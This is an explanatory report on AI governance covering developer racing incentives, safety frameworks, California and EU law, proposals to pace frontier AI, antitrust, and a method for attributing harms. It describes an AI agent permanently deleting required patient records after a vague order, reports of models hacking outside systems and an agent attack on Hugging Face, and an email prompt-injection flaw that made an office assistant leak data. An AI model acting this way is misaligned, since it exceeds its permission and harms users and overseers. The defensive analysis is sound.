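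One criticism of the fourth premise is that it overlooks ownership. People who own shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, could have both income and influence without working. But the value of property depends on the state's willingness to protect it, and a state that doesn't need its citizens might stop protecting theirs. This problem is worse if one company earns most of a country's income, because it can pay for lobbying and for much of the news that voters read, making voters less able to correct the company through the law. AI could also help people resist, for example by explaining a budget to a voter who couldn't afford an adviser.

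If all four premises hold, people would lose a lot of influence, but the claim that the loss would be permanent needs more support. The process would take years, and people would still have votes and courts for much of that time. The slowness also makes it dangerous, because the loss may never be bad enough on any one day to provoke a response. The argument is a good reason to protect elections, independent courts and broad ownership well before they come under strain, though it is little help in predicting when that will happen.

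### Institutions and resilience

How much time is available depends on what limits the speed of AI's effects. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which treats even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Many factories gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned whole buildings around small motors at each machine.

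Kapoor and colleagues don't think slowness is good in itself. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to ask whether regulators could make testing faster while keeping it safe, rather than assume, as some people do, that the delay settles how much AI can do. They also regard resistance to self-driving cars as harmful, since they consider the cars safer than human drivers.

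The view that AI's effects will arrive slowly fits workplaces better than homes. A hospital has to rewrite procedures and retrain staff before a model changes much, and the modest effects on employment so far are consistent with that. At home, a teenager can start using a model just by downloading an app. Bengio and colleagues note that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, so harm to users can spread long before institutions have adjusted.

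Kapoor and colleagues favour using many defences at once. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. Resilience is the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Examples include a hospital that can work from paper records for a week, a crisis line with enough staff, and a public register of injuries linked to chatbots. These measures don't depend on predicting which model will fail. They also don't depend on stopping capable models from spreading, which Kapoor and colleagues doubt is possible.

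That is an advantage for harms that build up slowly or have no single culprit. But institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to build defences against it, and a school or a small hospital has little money to spare for a backup it may never use. Resilience can also move the cost from the company to the public. A school that trains its teachers to notice pupils who have become dependent on a companion app is paying for a problem the app's maker helped to create, unless liability or a tax makes the maker cover the cost.

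## Rules and incentives for the companies that build models

A developer seldom pays the full cost of an accident that its model causes, and it may lose customers to a rival while it is still testing. Even a company that wants to be careful can therefore have good commercial reasons to release a model too early. Safety rules for developers have to change these incentives, either by making it more expensive to release too early or by reducing the commercial risk of waiting.

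### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model and can either release it now or spend three more months testing it. The market is worth $12 billion (all figures here are invented). If both release at the same time, they share it equally, but if only one releases now, it gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each early release also has a one in ten chance of causing an accident, and the public backlash would cost each company $20 billion, so every early release carries an expected loss of $2 billion for each company, whichever one made it.

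| Expected profit | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A $6 billion, B $6 billion | A nothing, B $8 billion |
| A releases now | A $8 billion, B nothing | A $2 billion, B $2 billion |

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to release a model now or wait. If B waits, A makes $8 billion by releasing now and $6 billion by waiting. If B releases now, A makes $2 billion by releasing now and nothing by waiting. Either way, A makes $2 billion more by releasing now, and the same is true for B. So both release early and make $2 billion each, when they could have made $6 billion each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger.

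The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which could be far larger than the companies' own losses. It also assumes that both companies judge the risk correctly. A company that believes the chance of an accident is only 1 per cent will think it gains $3.8 billion by releasing now. When several companies compete, the most optimistic one can influence how soon the others release.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next generation by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build better ones, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.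 BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. A company can wait longer without falling behind if its competitors have to wait too.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition may be the reason, but the executives may also have thought the warnings were mistaken.

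### What would make it pay to wait

If a company would gain $2 billion by releasing a model early, a fine deters it when the company expects to lose more than that from the fine. A $3 billion fine is enough if the regulator catches every early release, but if it catches only one in ten, the fine has to be more than $20 billion.

Verification can work without any fine, as long as each company can respond to what it learns. Suppose A and B each promise to wait for as long as the other does. If B secretly breaks the promise, it makes $8 billion. If A finds out in time and releases its own model too, B makes only $2 billion. Call the chance that A finds out in time *q*. B's expected profit from cheating, in billions of dollars, is then:

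2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 6*q*

When *q* is above one third, this is less than the $6 billion B makes by waiting. Inspectors would therefore not have to catch every breach, but they would have to catch a breach early, because A would have nothing to respond to if the report came six months later.

Shared standards make clear what the companies have promised. Without them, each company can sincerely believe that its own tests were thorough enough and that its rival's were not. Standards also help customers choose. If hospitals and banks refused to buy a model that hadn't passed agreed tests, the first company to release might get only $7 billion of the market. After the expected cost of an accident, it would make $5 billion, less than it would make by waiting. If its rival had released early, a company would still do better to wait, making $3 billion instead of $2 billion.

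In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this sort of effect a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from the company that benefits. The effect is likely to be stronger for inexpensive practices, such as publishing a risk report, than for those that make a company lose months of sales.

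### Models that stay inside the company

A company can hold back a model from customers and still use it in its own research. If the model makes research 50 per cent faster, six months of private use produce nine months of progress. The company then loses sales by delaying release but keeps its technical lead, and its competitors may not know how far ahead it is. Rules that apply only at release would not restrict this internal use.

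AI is doing a larger part of the work of building new AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Constantin reports that Anthropic has reached the threshold it set for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest jump in its Gemini models. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without people, but could soon be able to.

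Internal use also carries risks of its own, since the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

The weakest existing rules are those that companies write for themselves. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. Under a typical framework, if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it should pause if it can't provide them.

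*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

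The frameworks were weakest where a precise promise would have constrained the companies most. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Important decisions, like pausing development, were often described with phrases such as "may consider", and it was unclear who would make the final decision. On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors. In the two-company game, that is a promise to wait unless the other company releases, with no inspector to check whether it has.

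These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, and several companies have changed their policies since. Even so, outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never made, and a company that breaks a promise it did make mainly risks bad publicity. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

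### Duties in force in California and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. They must also summarize for the office the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

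The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the invented game, a company gained $2,000 million by releasing early, so a single such fine would make almost no difference. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is also unclear what counts as violating a framework. A promise to "consider" pausing is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause, so the law may reward vague promises. The law's main value is probably the information it gives the public and the state.

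The EU's AI Act imposes stronger duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and a report on each new model. Developers that don't sign the Code must meet the Act's requirements in another way.

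Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion. In the game, a fine that large would be enough if the company were certain to be caught, but too little if it had an even chance of getting away with it. The duties also apply only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so they do little to constrain how a company uses a model solely within its own laboratory in California.

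The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay therefore mainly affects harm from ordinary deployment, such as ten employers rejecting the same good applicants. Companies that sell and use these systems had said they needed more time and a set of agreed technical standards, but the people the systems assess will wait longer for protection.

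### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that laws like SB 53 were right when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but were no longer enough. He wanted rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

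By September he also wanted developers to slow down. He gave two reasons, the acceleration of research by AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, if more capable, could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer accepts embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models.
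2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Embedded evaluators come first because the other steps depend on knowing what is happening inside each company. In the game, they raise the chance that a company's rivals learn of a breach in time to respond. Evaluators could do this without revealing trade secrets, because they only need to report whether the company has kept its promise.

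Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit would depend on how well the findings apply to more capable models, and alignment training already has trouble carrying over from one setting to another.

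In his November essay, he turned the plan into proposals for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarises the five parts in the newsletter *AI*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as release. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Finally, they could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. States could still pass stricter laws.

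The waiting period is the newest idea, and it would have a greater effect as research speeds up. A 14-day wait adds 8 per cent to the time needed to build a new generation if the work takes 180 days, and 70 per cent if AI cuts the work to 20 days. However fast research became, a 14-day wait would limit a company to about 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six. But the company could keep using its previous model during the wait. It might also release many small improvements and call none of them significant, so regulators would need a reliable measure of capability.

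Anthropic has already taken some steps on its own. Besides the two delays, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, is moving more than 100 staff into safety and security work, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking any rule.

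### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. They agreed that developers should have four layers of control:

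- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they stay within their limits
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies and had not always worked. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

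The most useful commitment may be the promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, because competitors need a shared definition of how much testing is enough. None of the commitments would stop a company from releasing a model that its auditor had criticised.

The federal government intervenes more than the accord suggests. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A company that fears such an order has a strong reason to please the government,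 but doesn't know in advance how much testing would be enough.

### Compulsory testing and a ban

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would also limit AI research done by AI, with stricter limits as models do more of the work without people. If a capability became too dangerous, they could restrict a company's access to computing power or take stronger public control.

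Microsoft proposes extending duties beyond developers. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have to know who their customers are, and the most consequential AI systems would need an externally controlled "safety brake" that could stop them. Microsoft is a large supplier of computing power, so some of these duties would fall on its own business, and it would be well placed to meet them. Compulsory testing requires enough qualified government testers, and a slow or badly designed test could delay a harmless model while missing a dangerous one.

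Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

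An effective ban would end the two-company game, because neither company could gain by going first. It would also prevent any benefits from the banned systems. The bill has not become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
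| Companies' own frameworks | The company that wrote each one | Mostly the company itself | Bad publicity |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | California's emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| Anthropic's voluntary steps | Anthropic | Anthropic and its embedded evaluators | Bad publicity |
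| Amodei's proposed law | Developers at or near the frontier | Government or licensed testers; embedded evaluators | A block on training or release |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, morally | The companies, their auditors and their boards | No legal penalty |
| Microsoft's proposals | Frontier developers; suppliers of computing power | Government testers, independent assessors and the companies | No release; at worst, restricted computing power |
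| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers of superintelligence or its precursors | Presumably the new department | Criminal liability, according to Reason |

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them when they become inconvenient.

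Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work in the same office for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and one paid as much may depend on funding from people with money in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

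In his November essay, published after Karpf's criticism, Amodei addresses part of it by calling for a law that would require developers to use evaluators and let testers block a model. The problem of who pays the evaluators would remain. To address this, a government could charge developers a fee, choose the evaluators itself and bar them for a few years from working for any company they had inspected. METR's unflattering report on OpenAI shows that outsiders can criticise a company that gives them access, but OpenAI decided what METR could examine.

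The companies know things about their models that legislators don't, so legislators have good reason to take evidence from them. The companies' proposals can be right even when they are self-interested, but that self-interest is a good reason not to let the companies write the final text.

### Protection for established companies

Safety rules can also keep out new competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. A large developer might welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety.

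Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies from the main duties, as SB 53 does, or by covering only the frontier, as Amodei suggests. A limit on capability may help smaller companies catch up, since it stops the leader first. But a company that had nearly caught up would then face the full cost of complying, and the leader would keep its customers while everyone waited. Public funding for tests would reduce that cost and keep the standard the same.

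### Rivals abroad

If American companies slow down, Chinese companies may overtake them. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size if Chinese developers didn't slow down too.

Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips. Chinese developers also learn from American models by copying their answers, so slower American progress would probably slow them somewhat too. They also have their own reasons to fear a model that escapes control. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

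A hotline falls well short of verification, and neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories. The objection is therefore stronger against a long pause than against testing or a short wait, either of which could shrink the lead less than a serious accident would.

### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more or get worse products. An agreement to delay new models can look much the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. A company that pauses on its own is unlikely to break American law, because a violation requires some agreement between companies. A contract in which companies promise to notify each other and pause carries more legal risk, because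 a court might treat it as a restriction on output.

The promise that solved the two-company game, "I will wait if you do", is the kind of agreement that is suspect under competition law. Anthropic's 14-day wait carries less legal risk because it doesn't depend on what other companies do, but that is also why it is short.

A court may soon have to consider whether a joint slowdown would break antitrust law. After Amodei's September essay, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Google, alleging that the companies had publicly agreed to slow down together (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The users argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They will presumably have to show that the companies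 made an agreement and didn't merely express similar opinions in public.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law already allows genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

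Sharing test methods or warnings about a dangerous fault seems easy to defend under antitrust law, since it leaves every company free to compete, but agreeing on a release date is much harder to defend. A broad antitrust exemption would cover both, and companies could use it to protect their profits. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before releasing a model, the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

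## Cases that fit more than one pathway

Many harms depend on contributions from several people or systems, and those contributions can belong to different pathways. Three steps help to sort out such a case:

1. List what each person, organisation and AI system contributed.
2. Remove one contribution, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Then put it back and remove the next.
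3. For each contribution that the harm depended on, find a safeguard that would have stopped it and work out its cost, including the cost to people who were doing nothing wrong.

The second step, the removal test, resembles the legal "but for" test of causation. The third step favours the safeguard that would have prevented the harm most cheaply, regardless of who was most to blame.

### A vague order

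An invented case shows how the method works. The manager of a dental clinic sees that the shared drive is nearly full. She tells the clinic's AI agent to clear out anything nobody needs, meaning old staff rotas, and goes home. The agent deletes every file that nobody has opened for two years, including patient records that the clinic must keep by law. The IT company that installed the agent had given it permission to delete files permanently.

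| Contribution | Without it, would the clinic have lost the records? | Safeguard | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's vague order | No | Train staff to give precise orders | $2,000 |
| The agent's failure to ask first | No | Make the agent ask before it deletes anything | $1,000 of staff time |
| The IT company's choice to allow permanent deletion | No | Keep deleted files for 30 days | $100 |
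| An upgrade to a newer model the week before | Yes, the old model would have done the same | None | Nothing |

The records were lost only because the order, the failure to ask and the permanent deletion all occurred. It therefore makes little sense to assign each one a percentage of the loss, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

This is also why the case has two labels. The agent did something its user didn't want, which is classed as system behaviour, and the manager could have prevented it by being clearer. The deletion was permanent because the IT company had set it up that way, which is classed as ordinary company deployment.

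The clinic would do better to keep deleted files for a year and send the manager a list of them on Monday morning. That costs a little more than keeping them for 30 days, which looks like the best value, but it would probably work. Nobody had opened these files for two years, so more than a month might pass before anyone missed them.

### The images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on his social network, X. According to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026), it gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025. The Journal reports that users could alter photos of real people by typing a short request. Huge numbers of users asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photos, and it posted the results publicly.

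The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 65 per cent of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. Applied to the roughly 4.6 million images the sample came from, that share gives about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. This total is higher than the Times' estimate partly because it also includes images of men and children.

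The nonprofit estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children from only about 100 images in its sample. Even if its AI-assisted analysis classified every image correctly, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The nonprofit did not check whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so some of the images of adults may have been harmless.

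Grok would have made few of these images if users hadn't requested them, and some of those users would have gone elsewhere if Grok hadn't been available. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that ten leading "nudifying" websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. Someone determined to humiliate a particular woman could have used one of those. But it is hard to believe that millions of such images would have appeared on a mainstream social network within days if the network's own chatbot hadn't been making and posting them.

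The Grok deepfake case involves both misuse by individuals and ordinary deployment by a company. X stressed the users' part, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The users did deserve blame, but finding and punishing thousands of them takes far more effort than changing one product. X restricted the feature on 14 January, about three weeks after launch, although the separate Grok app reportedly still let users undress people in images (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The restrictions that month included a ban on edits that put real people in revealing clothes, which takes very little away from honest users. Another measure limited the image tools to paying customers, which would reduce the number of abusers but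 leave the rest with a working tool.

### How the EU divided the duty

Regulators in Britain, Ireland and the EU opened investigations under existing law, and the EU also adopted a new ban. In March 2026, national governments added the ban to the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It took effect on 2 December.

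The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. It gives the company and the user separate duties:

- A company may not sell or launch a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not do so if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
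- A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

A case like Grok's can therefore lead to penalties for both the company and the user, and neither can avoid them by blaming the other. The explanatory notes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same law under its official number, say that someone who uses a badly protected tool for lawful purposes does nothing wrong. They suggest safeguards such as filters, refusal training and systems for detecting abuse. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German campaign group, had argued in April that companies with proper safeguards should not be liable when others get round them. The final law partly reflects this position, but it requires companies to anticipate foreseeable ways of getting round their safeguards and to correct misuse they learn about.

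It is less clear how many users the ban covers. The law's rule for users applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people who use AI for purely personal activities. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. If the definition applies as written, national criminal law may pose a greater legal risk to an ordinary X user than the ban does.

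Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but only if authorities enforce the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten leading nudifying sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, well above Indicator's figure for the previous October, although the two groups may have tracked different sites. One day is too short to judge the ban, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the Parliament had already complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

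Where a site's owner is out of reach, the removal test identifies the companies that bring it customers. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* explains that people often find these tools mainly through app stores, and also through search engines. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they are addressing the problem. Even if these companies act, the underlying models remain available. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited image tools on Hugging Face and found that only 3 per cent moderated their own output.

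Vergnolle (2026) asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. She argues that the EU's existing law on online platforms should have helped to prevent the Grok scandal. The new ban makes the company's duty much more explicit, but a clearer duty won't achieve much against sites that already ignore the law.

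### Instructions planted by an outsider

An agent that reads emails, web pages and documents will read some written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them. The agent may follow these instructions as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw that allowed it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A single email could have made the assistant leak private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

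If such an attack succeeds, it is misuse because the outsider intended the harm, or use by a state if the outsider works for one. It is also system behaviour, because the model has done something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a harmful instruction from the user, which, read literally, excludes this case.

The two labels lead to very different safeguards. A developer can close the account of a spy who rents its model under a false name, but this attacker doesn't need an account, and the police may never identify him. Safeguards for system behaviour are therefore the most useful, even though the attack is malicious.

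The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that stealing data in this way takes an agent that can read private information, reads material from strangers and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Training the agent to ignore planted instructions is less reliable. If it has an independent 1 per cent chance of obeying each one, an attacker who plants 100 has a 63 per cent chance that it will obey at least one. Allowing the agent to write only to approved addresses doesn't depend on its judgement, but then it can't reply to a new customer, and a planted instruction could still make it delete something.

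### Campaign advertising

Political campaigns are neither states nor AI companies, and "individuals and small groups" does not describe a national party well. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) takes its total from Poynter's count for the US midterm elections in November 2026. The total was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90 per cent of the ads. The increase implies a 2024 count of only about $60,000, so the multiple is large mostly because the starting point was small.

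The $187 million doesn't measure harm either. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses ranging from replacements for stock footage to deepfakes, including one that shows a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Replacing stock footage of a wheat field with an artificial picture misleads hardly anyone. Inventing an opponent's words to deceive voters is misuse, and a campaign that does so, however large, belongs with other non-government groups when cases are sorted by intent.

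The removal test is easy to apply to a single deepfake. If the campaign decides against making the ad, there is no ad. Without AI, the campaign could still hire an impersonator or edit a real speech misleadingly, but the result may cost more or be less convincing.

The test works badly for a wider harm, that voters may stop believing genuine videos. Removing any one campaign's deepfakes would make little difference while others continued, so if the test were taken literally, no campaign would count as responsible. We should instead ask what would have happened if no campaign had used unlabelled deepfakes. Structural risks in general have to be tested this way, by removing all the contributions together.

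One possible safeguard is to make labels compulsory for everyone, so that no campaign loses by being the only honest one. Fortune reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 per cent of which did not disclose it. Labels would cost little, though some voters would ignore them. Stronger rules conflict with protections for political speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Developers can also train their models not to imitate real candidates, but a campaign could then switch to an open-weight model.

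### The dispute over accidents and misuse

Some researchers object to dividing harms by intent. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, focuses mainly on existential risks, or "x-risks". He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because much of the harm would fall on other people, as it does with climate change. He argues that calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable when the developers should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests someone intended it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks many people are instead willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

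Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" often does imply blame when it refers to a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to tell developers to be more careful and to overlook the incentives that make them careless.

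Much of this is about wording, and people evidently hear "accident" differently. But commenters on Krueger's post also raised cases that don't fit neatly into either category. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagined two countries that each use AI to win a war, and everyone dies. He wouldn't call this an accident, because the systems do what the generals wanted, and neither country has to be a "bad actor". Rob Bensinger mentioned a would-be dictator who loses control of his own AI. He would call this an accident, since the man's aims no longer affect the outcome. By the removal test, the man's ambition and the loss of control were both necessary, because either a police investigation or better alignment could have prevented the disaster.

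Krueger is right that dividing all AI risk into accident and misuse works poorly. Intent is still useful to consider, because a company has to treat a thief differently from a faulty agent. Byrnes also fairly points out that newcomers often assume an AI catastrophe must involve somebody who wanted it, so the distinction helps to explain how one could happen without anyone intending it.

The removal test avoids part of the argument because it is about prevention rather than guilt. It also suits the mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives that *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes. The Grok case involved malicious users and a company that launched a tool without adequate safeguards. The company may also have had an incentive to launch quickly, because new features attract attention. People can act on all of these causes without first ranking them.

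Intentions can also be too vague to sort cases by. Krueger suggested treating them as incomplete specifications. For example, the clinic manager didn't intend to keep the patient records or to delete them, because she hadn't thought about them.

### Risks that feed each other

One pathway can also lead into another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company that saves money on security under pressure from competitors. Its model leaks, and a malicious group uses it. The harm requires the competitive pressure, the poor security and the group's intentions, but a team that studied only misuse would probably never look at the company's security budget. In another of their examples, an arms race puts more powerful weapons under AI control, so a later loss of control kills more people.

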